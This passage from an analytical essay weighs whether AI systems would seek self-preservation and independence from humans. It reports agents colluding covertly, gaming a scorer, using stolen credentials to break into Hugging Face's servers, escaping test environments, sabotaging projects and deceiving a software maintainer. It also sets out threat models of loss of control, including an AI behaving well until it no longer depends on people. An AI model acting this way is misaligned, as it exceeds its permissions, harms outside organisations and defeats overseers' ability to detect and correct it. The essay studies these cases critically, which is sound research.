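Tests can also overstate a model's resistance to shutdown. In DeepMind's re-test, Gemini 2.5 Pro often considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. It did so in 33 percent of the noncompliant runs without a prior instruction about shutdown and in 89 percent of those with one. A model that takes outwitting the notice to be part of the task may resist in the test but comply in actual use.

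A small calculation shows how far off a measured rate can be. Let s be the share of runs in which a model takes the situation for a test, a its rate of resistance in those runs, and b its rate in the others. The measured rate is

m = s × a + (1 − s) × b

As an invented example, suppose that s is 90 percent. If one model resists in 1 percent of the runs it takes for tests (a) and 40 percent of the others (b), researchers will measure a rate of about 5 percent. If a second model resists in 50 percent of the runs it takes for puzzles and 2 percent of the others, they will measure about 45 percent. In real use, where there is no test to notice, we would expect each model to resist at rate b. The second model would then resist one-twentieth as often as the first, although its measured rate was nine times higher. Researchers therefore need to know a and b separately.

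Lynch and colleagues tried to separate runs in which a model suspected a test from runs in which it did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the project in seven of those 12 runs (58 percent) and in four of the other eight (50 percent). These rates are too close to tell apart with so few runs. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down, and what it writes may not reflect what led to its choice.

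Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and adjusted them to particular models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Such a search can show that a behaviour exists, but not how common it is. A model may also score low only because nobody has found a scenario that makes it fail.

Several models have acted to preserve themselves in experiments, which matters for the motive premise because some critics infer from the absence of evolution that AI systems will not do this. But the premise concerns dispositions that hold across many situations, and these tests last from minutes to hours and use a threat that the researchers supply. They also focus on survival, so they provide little evidence about whether models gather resources or seek control when nobody threatens them. Records of agents at work can cover much longer periods and situations that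 nobody designed, but investigators then have to work out the cause of a behavior without being able to rerun the same day with different instructions.

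## What deployed systems have done

People keep some AI systems and drop others, which could favour systems that are good at staying in use. More direct evidence about the motive premise comes from 2026, when several groups of AI agents broke into computers that nobody had given them access to.

### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Some users had talked to GPT-4o every day for more than a year and mourned it like a friend. After users protested, OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only about 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day.

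GPT-4o stayed in service about six months longer because people liked its manner, so in a loose sense a trait helped a system persist. But OpenAI controlled the copies throughout, and the trait came from earlier training, partly on users' ratings, which tend to reward flattery. An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days and admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

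The change to GPT-5 matters more for selection. Users complained that it was cold, and OpenAI soon made it warmer, so the new model took on a trait of the one people had defended. A company that keeps doing this will end up with models that users defend, even if no model wants to survive. This is still the breeder scenario, with customers among the breeders. It would become dangerous if users' attachment protected a model that its developer wanted to withdraw for safety reasons. OpenAI gave in quickly in 2025, but the dispute was mainly about taste, and a single reprieve can't show what a company would do when more was at stake.

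### Personas that users pass on

From about April 2025, some people's long conversations with chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, became mystical. The chatbot adopted a name and a character, talked about spirals and awakening, and encouraged the user to share its message. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) collects such cases from online forums. Users posted "seeds", prompts that lead a chatbot to take on a similar persona in a new conversation. Some also posted messages for other AI systems to read.

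These personas come closer than GPT-4o to natural selection without a breeder. The prompts vary, a new persona resembles the one its prompt came from, and a persona that asks users to post its prompt will probably get more copies than one that doesn't. Similarly, chain letters include an instruction to send copies to ten people because letters without it died out. This kind of selection doesn't require the letters to want anything.

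Whether selection shaped the personas is less clear. GPT-4o might have produced much the same character in thousands of separate conversations, without anyone passing it on. Anthropic reported in 2025 that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other without a seed, usually drifted towards spiritual themes. To separate the two explanations, researchers could start some conversations with a seed and others with a mystical text of the same length that lacks the request to share, then count how many users post the result. Even if the seeds spread better, they would still depend on human users to copy them and on a company to run the model.

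### Copies and variants of open models

When a model's weights are public, people can fine-tune it (train it a little further on new data) or merge it with a related model by combining the two sets of weights. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them.

Models from the same family resembled each other, but two models with the same parent tended to be more alike than a parent and its child. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, because a child differs from its parent by one set of mutations and from its sibling by two. Siblings were probably more alike because people changed many models in the same direction. This supports Boudry's view that open models have many breeders rather than none.

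Some of the changes could nevertheless help a model to spread. Licences drifted from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones, which make further copying easier, often in breach of the parent model's licence. The study measured the drift but not its cause, and users may simply have disliked the restrictions. Other users deliberately remove the tendency to refuse requests that the original developer trained into a model, then publish the result. The developer can't recall the copies.

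### The attack on Hugging Face

None of these systems took anything that people had not given it. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents that were not serving customers broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in what it thought was an isolated environment.

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they read messages, records of the agents' actions, and the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked.

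OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone. Some had impossible tasks because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in. On 8 July, one of them noticed that it could leave messages on a shared server meant for installing software, and it asked for help. Others found the messages and answered. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

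Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, although OpenAI's version made no such check. So they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and some hoped files on Hugging Face would show how it worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet. By the afternoon of 11 July agents were running commands on the company's servers, and about 700 took part in all. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

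OpenAI describes the aim a little differently, as a search for solutions to the tasks. METR sorted the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most had both aims:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
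| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program that it had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of them the scorer was the main reason, and for about 30 it was solutions or records. The third row is the most relevant to the motive premise. Two-thirds of the agents wanted access that might be useful for many purposes, which is what Omohundro and Bostrom expected of agents with almost any goal. But these agents all had much the same goal, so the incident can't show how wide a range of goals would lead agents to want such access.

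These counts are less reliable than the number of messages. The records were so long that METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

### Signs of a survival drive

Many of the agents in the attack were quite willing to end their own runs, though a reader's comment under Boudry's essay on what AI wants describes the attack as "functional self-preservation and replication". The agents did back up their notes, keep stolen access and pass on work before their runs ended. But coordinating agents also recruited others for experiments that would probably crash the recruits or ruin their chance of passing. In METR's account, one agent received permission to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath", and it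 decided to run the experiment. Another concluded "Sacrifice rational" because it believed it could no longer pass, even though it still had a very large budget of computing time.

This is good evidence against an ordinary survival drive. It fits agents that value running time as a means to a passing score and give it up readily once they think they have failed. A few agents were more hesitant. One dropped a risky experiment to protect its own score, which is plainly about the task. Another cited its "gut" as a reason not to throw away its remaining budget, which could also be a weak preference for going on or an imitation of how a reluctant person would write.

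Self-sacrifice can evolve among relatives. A worker bee dies defending a hive full of them, and about 95 percent of these agents were copies of a single model. But bees evolved this behaviour over many generations of competition between colonies, and the agents have no such history. OpenAI's simpler explanation is that it had trained the model to work with other agents through an official tool, and the model seems to have carried the habit over to unauthorised channels.

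The agents also knew that they were breaking the rules. METR found that they often called the attack out of scope and sometimes questioned its ethics. But of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 percent joined in. One explained, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because that would be social engineering. None alerted a human, and at most six considered doing so.

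### What passed from one agent to another

The message board also worked as a form of inheritance. One agent set up a mailbox and got no replies. Another independently had the same idea, and its version caught on and spread to agents that arrived later, which copied it. Methods for sharing files and for faking parts of the record spread similarly, and the agents kept the ones other agents found useful.

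OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents running a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the software server. The second model's weights had not changed, but its agents could now do something they had not worked out for themselves.

This was closer to the ecosystem scenario than anything in ordinary chatbot use, because no person chose which methods survived. A kind of culture spread among the agents, made up of notes, tools and passwords. OpenAI still started every agent and paid for its computing time, and the agents stopped when the runs ended, so the incident adds little to the case for the persistence premise. But it shows that useful methods can accumulate among agents within days, without anyone retraining a model or the model copying itself.

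### What the training had rewarded

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave some agents training tasks that they could not complete by the permitted route. On 12 May, one agent could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note on a shared server asking other agents to upload the file. OpenAI later found that its training had given positive rewards for several tricks of this kind. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a hidden piece of software found a way to reach the original and copied it. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a certain time but had no tool for doing so, so it took control of the whole machine and changed the time.

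The agent imagined earlier, which learns to keep passwords because they help it finish long tasks, therefore has real counterparts. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack. That would fit with training having rewarded the probing, but the model was also becoming more capable, so it may have found more openings for that reason alone. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without rewarding the probing.

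There is better evidence about what set the behaviour off. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents also work longer on tasks they can't solve, and OpenAI found that those with more time to reason were more likely to join the board. So the comparison can't separate the effect of frustration from that of persistence. Either way, the agents sought access mainly when it might help with a task they could not otherwise finish.

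Boudry describes the goals of digital systems as "myopic, narrow, circumscribed", which fits the agents' goal of passing one test. Their means were broader and included stolen credentials and another company's servers. Boudry also says that an AI system will just sit there unless someone asks it for something. The incident doesn't contradict him, since the agents were all working on tasks that OpenAI had set. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack and thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". For the motive premise, this means that agents can seek access and resources without an evolutionary history, any hostility or much concern for their own survival. The incident doesn't show whether they would go on to seek lasting control, because the agents in July were only trying to pass a test.

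### The incident at the AI Security Institute

Less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in a routine test of hacking skills took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the technical paper's dates for the incident, 25 to 28 July, and its conclusion that the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

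AISI ran seven models in 122 attempts at two challenges. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in ten of the attempts, or about 8 percent. Seventeen of the 19 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent directed what may have been sustained deception at the real maintainer of a piece of software, who rejected the agent's code.

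The agents' actions were more excusable than those of the agents at OpenAI. AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards, deliberately given the agents internet access, and not told them explicitly what they must not do there. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI thought these were among the factors that might have contributed to the actions. Clearer rules might have prevented some of the 19 actions, but they would not have been enough in the ExploitGym case, where the instructions allowed only one route and the agents discussed that restriction at length.

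One model accounted for a large share of the actions, which suggests that such behaviour depends on details of training or ability rather than simply on being an AI agent. But the actions clustered in a few runs, so the figures are a poor guide to how often each model would misbehave elsewhere.

### Developers' responses

Developers can respond to bad behaviour in ways that have no equivalent among wild animals. On 20 July OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests. By 23 July it reported that it had stopped all work with the family of models behind the attack and locked away their weights, although it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. It also halted training of the main model and of others derived from it. This is a strong form of breeder control, since one company could stop almost every copy of a model within days. It could do so only because it had not published the weights, as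 it could not have stopped other people's copies of an open model.

A gentler response is to retrain the model. Boudry argues that deception currently harms a model's prospects because companies train it out of the next release, which he calls "domestication working as advertised". OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update is a good example. The July incident is harder for him to explain, because the company's own training had rewarded the behaviour before anyone noticed. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cheating methods it has seen, but some still get through. The methods that remain will tend to be the ones overseers find hardest to catch, as in the earlier selection model.

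OpenAI also reports that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they had the instructions and software that its customers use. This supports the view that people can control such behaviour, although the result comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments. It shows that the instructions and software suppress the behaviour, but the model may still be disposed to it.

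All these responses depend on somebody noticing the problem, and OpenAI was slow to do so:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents in training begin to use the shared server as a message board |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board, but they decide not to stop the test |
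| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over the server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume on a new server |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken into its systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the break-in to its own agents |

Sixty-eight days passed between the first use of the message board and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. For part of this time, OpenAI was also training the model that led the attack, and that model could reach the message board and the internet. OpenAI controlled the copying of the model but did not know everything it was selecting for.

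The attack on Hugging Face was one of several incidents that came to light late. CTech, an Israeli news site, relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's review found more cases of agents breaking out of their test environments, although one source said none of those agents appeared to have left the company's network. Anthropic reported similar breaches at the end of July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that they happened in badly configured tests going back to April.

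Companies may also know about an incident and not disclose it. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, and unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. A developer that doesn't disclose an incident can still retrain its own model, but other developers won't know to check whether theirs are learning the same behavior.

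## Dependence on human-maintained chips, power and data centers

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on machines that OpenAI paid for and could switch off. All AI systems depend on people in this way, and this dependence is critics' best objection to the persistence premise. In tests, models have copied weights to other servers, but copying weights doesn't produce new hardware.

*Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the report of a 1980 NASA study team, distinguishes starting up a machine from making one. It describes a long row of industrial robots in which only the first works, because each of the others is complete except for a fuse. The first robot picks a fuse off a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up as an exact duplicate. In a sense the robot has reproduced, but nearly all the work went into building the neighbour. The team compares this to a virus,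 which injects its DNA into a bacterium and uses the bacterium's machinery to make more viruses. A language model that installs itself on a rented server similarly relies on a machine that has already been built.

The team treats reproduction as a matter of degree, because every organism relies on its surroundings. But an AI system needs chips that only people make, whereas the grain a mouse needs would grow without mice.

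### From quartz to a working data center

Most leading AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips. The chain that produces them and keeps them running has at least nine steps:

| Step | What happens | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | Furnaces turn quartz into silicon, and chemical plants purify it | Many, but most of the purest quartz, for the crucibles that hold molten silicon, comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina |
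| Wafers | Machines pull large crystals out of molten silicon and slice them into discs | Five companies make most of them |
| Lithography | Light prints the circuit patterns on the wafer | Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines for the finest patterns |
| Fabrication | A factory adds and etches layers for about three months | TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most leading AI chips |
| Memory | Other factories make stacks of fast memory chips | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of them |
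| Packaging and assembly | Factories join processors to memory and build them into servers | TSMC does much of the packaging; many companies build servers |
| Power | Power stations, lines and transformers deliver electricity | Many operators, but three companies make most large gas turbines |
| Cooling | Pumps, fans and chillers remove the heat | Many |
| Repair | Technicians find and replace broken parts | Staff at each site |

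Lithography has the fewest suppliers. ASML's most advanced machines fire a laser at tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, which makes the tin give off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors from the German company Zeiss then direct the light onto the wafer. Each machine has about 100,000 parts, many from suppliers whose own machines and staff are hard to replace. An AI system making its own chips without people would have to reproduce this whole network or find a simpler method.

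### Closure

The NASA team used the word "closure" for an industrial system's ability to make everything it consists of. Complete closure requires the system to shape all the materials it needs, generate enough energy and control every process without outside help. If it can do only part of this, someone has to supply the rest.

The team designed a 100-ton "seed" factory for the Moon. Robots would mine the soil, and the factory would extract the useful elements and turn them into parts for more machinery. The team estimated that the seed could make 100 tons of its own components in a year. If each new factory did the same, there would be 512 factories in the tenth working year.

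Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that 90 to 96 percent closure was possible for factories that made products other than copies of themselves. Engineers called the missing 4 to 10 percent "vitamin parts" because a factory needs small amounts of them but cannot make them. Examples are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

A lunar factory could get its vitamin parts, the ones it can't make itself, from Earth, but an AI economy without people would have no outside supplier. Suppose a 100-ton factory makes 96 percent of its own weight, so each copy needs 4 tons of outside parts. With 400 tons in a warehouse, the factory and its descendants could build 100 copies, in less than seven years if the number of factories doubled every year. Growth would then stop, and so would any repairs that needed those parts. For AI, the missing 4 percent would probably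 include the chips, so a high percentage can make a system look much closer to self-sufficiency than it is.

The last few percent of the materials also require the most lunar soil. The team calculated how many kilograms of soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of finished product. It would need between 2 and 14 kilograms to supply over 90 percent of the materials. To supply all of them, the team's own design, which used 18 elements, would need 45 kilograms, and a factory that used the 84 elements found in American industry would need nearly 3,000. An AI economy could therefore make its task much easier by using simpler machines, but today's chips need dozens of elements and very pure materials.

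Complete closure may still be possible. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who reported the same NASA work, explain when the list of necessary machines ends. Each missing part requires a machine to make it, and that machine may need new parts of its own. If each part adds half a new part on average, a list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 and stops, but if each adds one or more, the list never ends. The human economy makes all its own machines, so the list can end. But that economy is enormous and includes people, and the NASA team concluded that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

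### How long chips would last without repair

An AI system that could not make chips might still survive for a while on existing ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, has data for estimating how long. Over 54 days, a training job on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and failures of the GPUs' fast memory caused 72.

The report attributes 148 of the 419 interruptions to faulty GPUs and gives this share as 30.1 percent, but 148 is 35.3 percent of 419. The error is small and probably lies in the percentage, because the counts for all causes add up to 419 while the percentages add up to only about 95.

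If all 220 of these failures were permanent, the yearly failure rate per GPU would be

λ = (220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 0.091

or about 9 percent. With a constant failure rate and no replacements, the number of working GPUs after t years is N₀e^(−λt), where N₀ is the number at the start. The time until half of them have failed is

ln 2 / λ ≈ 7.6 years

About 40 percent would still work after ten years and about 1 percent after fifty.

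This rate is probably too high, because most failures are not permanent. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that a system called ByteRobust detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, or about four per GPU, yet the machines spent 97 percent of the time on useful training. They could not have done so if each failure had destroyed a GPU. At Meta, people had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, because software handled the other interruptions.

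Newer data from Meta gives a wider range. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. GPU and memory faults caused 30 percent of them. If each server holds eight GPUs, that is faults in about 3 percent of GPUs a year and a half-life of about 22 years. The paper also estimates one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. With the same mix of causes, that would again be about 9 percent a year and a half-life of nearly eight years.

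Counts of interruptions can also overstate the number of broken machines. In the 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions from numerical errors came from only seven servers. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that chips don't fail faster as they age, and no cluster of modern GPUs has run long enough to test that. Durability also varies between chip generations. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that Nvidia's H100 runs twice as long between failures as the older A100.

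An AI system could make its supply of chips last longer by keeping most of them in reserve. Suppose it had a million GPUs but ran only 10,000 at a time. At a failure rate of 9 percent a year, it would lose about 900 annually, so the stock would last more than a thousand years if stored GPUs never failed. Stored electronics do age, so the real figure would be much lower, but it could still be decades. A system with enough spare chips could therefore put off replacing ASML and TSMC for a long time, as long as something could install the spares and keep the power on.

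### Power and cooling

Power would be a problem much sooner. Data centers depend on the grid, which people balance hour by hour, and their backup is usually batteries that last minutes and diesel generators with fuel for a few days. If everyone stopped work, automatic controls would run the grid for a while, but nobody would repair fallen lines or restart plants that had shut down. Gas plants depend on pipelines that need maintenance, and coal plants would use up their stockpiles within weeks or months. Some hydroelectric dams might run longer. No one has tested how long a large grid would last unattended, but days or weeks is much more plausible than years.

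AI training also puts an unusual strain on the grid. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that when tens of thousands of GPUs pause or restart together, power use can change by tens of megawatts at once.

Cooling is even more urgent, because nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. If the pumps or fans fail, a densely packed room can overheat within minutes, and the chips then slow down or shut down. A cooling system also needs clean filters and, in many designs, a constant supply of water.

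A data center stops running when any essential part fails, so it could shut down after a week even if its chips could have worked for another twenty years. A small site with solar panels, batteries and a few capable robots might run far longer than a huge one that depends on a gas pipeline.

### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed in January 2026 that people who forecast powerful AI should ask when it will no longer need human support. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines this milestone as an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. The population includes the chips, factories, mines, power plants and robots as well as the software. If every person died in a plague, it could repair what broke and keep making copies of itself. At the time of writing, Cotra thought AI might reach this milestone within five to ten years.

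The definition of self-sufficiency depends on what people have built as well as what AI could do in principle. If AI systems knew how to run a power plant but people still ran all the power plants, the AI population would not be self-sufficient.

Cotra also names three milestones for automating an industry, including the production of AI itself:

- Adequacy: machines can just barely keep the industry going without people, even if output collapses.
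- Parity: losing the AI systems would slow the industry more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: output would rise if people left.

Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner now only hinders a chess program. According to Cotra, no major industry has reached even adequacy. Tractors, for example, have multiplied what a farmer can produce, but they would sit idle without farmers. She expects AI research to pass these milestones before AI production does, because research needs few robots. Self-sufficiency corresponds roughly to adequacy in the whole chain that produces AI.

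### The debate about robots

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 Asterisk magazine discussion with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years at more than half. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

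Cotra and Lee disagree first about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls them, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. A human body also works for decades and heals its own cuts. Lee suspects that a robot with comparable abilities might need a technology as different from steel and plastic as a bird is from an aeroplane.

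Lee's other main argument is that cost and repair will delay the spread of humanoid robots. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots from the company Starship working well and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company grew, but the robots still aren't everywhere, apparently because repairs and human helpers took up too much of the profit. For humanoids, he allows ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots.

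This estimate is closer to Cotra's reasoning than it looks. She says companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and asks whether one should extrapolate if production doubles annually. Starting from 10,000 a year, factories would have made about 10 million robots after ten years, 100 million after a little over thirteen and a billion after nearly seventeen. Cotra thinks millions of bodies would be enough to maintain an AI population of reasonable size, so ten years could be barely enough if the trend starts with today's robots. If it starts only once a robot can do most human work, as Lee believes, the same doubling would reach that number much later.

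How long robots last matters as much as how many are made. A factory that makes 10 million robots a year has about 190,000 working at any time if each lasts a week, but 50 million if each lasts five years. Demand for a capable robot would be nearly unlimited because billions of people do physical work, as Denain and Rivière (2026) agree in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, but robots, unlike software, have to be built in factories.

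Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, other people might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on these tasks by then because it is profitable, and that more general systems could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Trial and error would work better for an AI system that started while experts were still around than for one that had to restart a supply chain after it had failed.

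One weakness in Lee's evidence is that Starship's delivery robots spread slowly because they had to make a profit, whereas an AI economy without people would not have to compete with cheap human labour. But the robots that economy needed would have to be built before the people were gone, and companies are unlikely to build millions of robots that cost more than the workers they replace. Unless AI systems already controlled a large part of industry, they would depend on the same kind of commercial decisions that held back Starship.

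Old forecasts of automation are another reason for caution. The NASA team thought in 1980 that its lunar factory needed only technology conceivable within two decades. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese study from the 1970s that forecast a factory with a crew of ten instead of about 750 workers. Factories have automated a great deal since then, but people still tend them. Lee expects this pattern to continue, with machines taking over 95 to 99 percent of a job and a person doing the rest. The best reply is that those forecasters had nothing like today's AI. Their factories lacked a control system that could deal with the unexpected, and progress has been fastest in this area.

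Cotra also thinks a superintelligent system might do without humanoid robots by directing laboratory work to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Such machines would bypass most of the supply chain, but nobody has built one, so the forecast depends almost entirely on what one thinks a superintelligence could invent.

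### What extinction would require

RAND, an American research organisation, studied in 2025 whether AI could kill every human if it tried. The lead researcher, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change, and concluded that AI would need four things:

1. an objective to cause extinction;
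2. control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
4. the ability to carry on without people to support it.

The last requirement follows from how hard it is to kill everyone. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. An AI system would have to find the survivors after the society that supplied its electricity had collapsed.

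This is a weaker requirement than Cotra's. To kill the survivors, a system would have to keep running for perhaps some years. It could do so with stored fuel, spare chips and existing robots, without making any new chips. It would need full self-sufficiency only if its goals included continuing to run afterwards or took longer to achieve.

The argument that dependence on humans would restrain AI is weaker if AI systems have no survival drive, as Boudry and others argue. A system that values its own survival has a strong reason not to destroy the people who maintain it. A system without that drive has this reason only if its goals require it to keep running. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack accepted the end of their own runs in exchange for a useful experiment. The prospect of a blackout would not deter a system that had a harmful goal and was similarly willing to stop running.

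RAND's first requirement also limits what the study can tell us about the displacement argument. Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, but in all of them AI set out to kill people. Displacement can happen without that intent, as it did when the Alabama Power Company killed snails without setting out to.

### Control without self-sufficiency

Physical dependence is a much weaker barrier to loss of control. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), defines loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Oversight can fail in this way while people still run every power station.

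According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), today's systems would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before humanity could lose control of them. The article does not include making chips or repairing power lines among these abilities.

Rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. Around 1900, about a thousand senior British civil servants, with an army made up mostly of Indians, governed nearly 300 million people in India. They relied on Indian farmers for food, but this did not give the farmers control of the government. Dependence did give Indians some power, and strikes and boycotts later helped end British rule, but only after decades of organisation. Freitas and Zachary note that a factory can reproduce with the help of people living in it.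 An AI system that controlled an economy with people working in it would likewise have everything it needed to reproduce, without replacing anyone.

The simplest way for an AI system to keep the workers it needs would be to pay them. Cotra guesses that it now takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI systems. Nearly all of them already work for wages. A technician in a chip factory doesn't know whose models will run on the chips. If an AI system controlled a company's money, most of the company's suppliers would have no reason to notice a change.

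It could use persuasion to protect itself from the few who did notice. Users of GPT-4o got OpenAI to bring the model back within days, although the model had not organised them. Many people would oppose switching off a system that provided them with income, medicine or company.

Coercion would be harder on this scale. Lee imagines people with cameras and earpieces who do exactly what an AI system tells them. He thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace human workers, but he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He also thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because someone has to be at each mine and in each crawl space where a robot gets stuck. Cotra expects robots to reduce that number. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough, even if everyone else refused.

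Until then people have leverage, but some forms of it act much faster than others. If ASML's engineers went on strike, the world would lose its only source of the most advanced lithography machines, but existing chips would keep working for years. Cutting the power stops a data center in minutes, but an AI system may have copies in many data centers, and the same grid supplies hospitals and water pumps. To use this leverage, people would need to know that something was wrong, agree on it and accept the harm to themselves.

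### Waiting, and automation by people

An AI system that needs people only for now might behave well until it no longer needs them, and until then it would look just like a system people could trust. Suppose it expects to become self-sufficient in ten years, and each year there is a 5 percent chance that people will retrain it or otherwise end its plans. Its chance of lasting that long is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If an attempt to take control were certain to succeed after ten years, waiting would be a better plan than an attempt today with a less than 60 percent chance of success.

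The 5 percent assumption is generous to the system. Developers replace most models within a year or two, so a model that waited would need its successors to keep its goal. The self-preservation experiments lasted hours at most and found motives that often changed with the wording of a prompt. They give little evidence that current models could carry out a plan that requires waiting, though longer-lived agents with stable memories would be better placed to try. Dependence on people gives developers time to find such a goal but doesn't remove it.

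People might also remove the barrier themselves. Cotra points out that AI companies are already straining TSMC's capacity, so there is a strong commercial reason to build more chip factories and automate the work that limits them. Lee doubts that automation would make an existing factory much faster, but he agrees that anyone who could build more factories would profit. Mining, power and robotics companies have similar incentives. Each could replace its workers for ordinary business reasons, without any AI system seeking independence. If they all did, the persistence premise would become true.

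Evolution would play no part in this, just as it played none when American farmers replaced horses with tractors. The process would be hard to see from inside any one company. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole chain, count how many people could stop work today without affecting the AI population, and track that number over time. Her figure of tens of millions is a guess, so there is no reliable way yet to tell how quickly the number is falling.

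## Whether an indifferent AI would destroy what humans need

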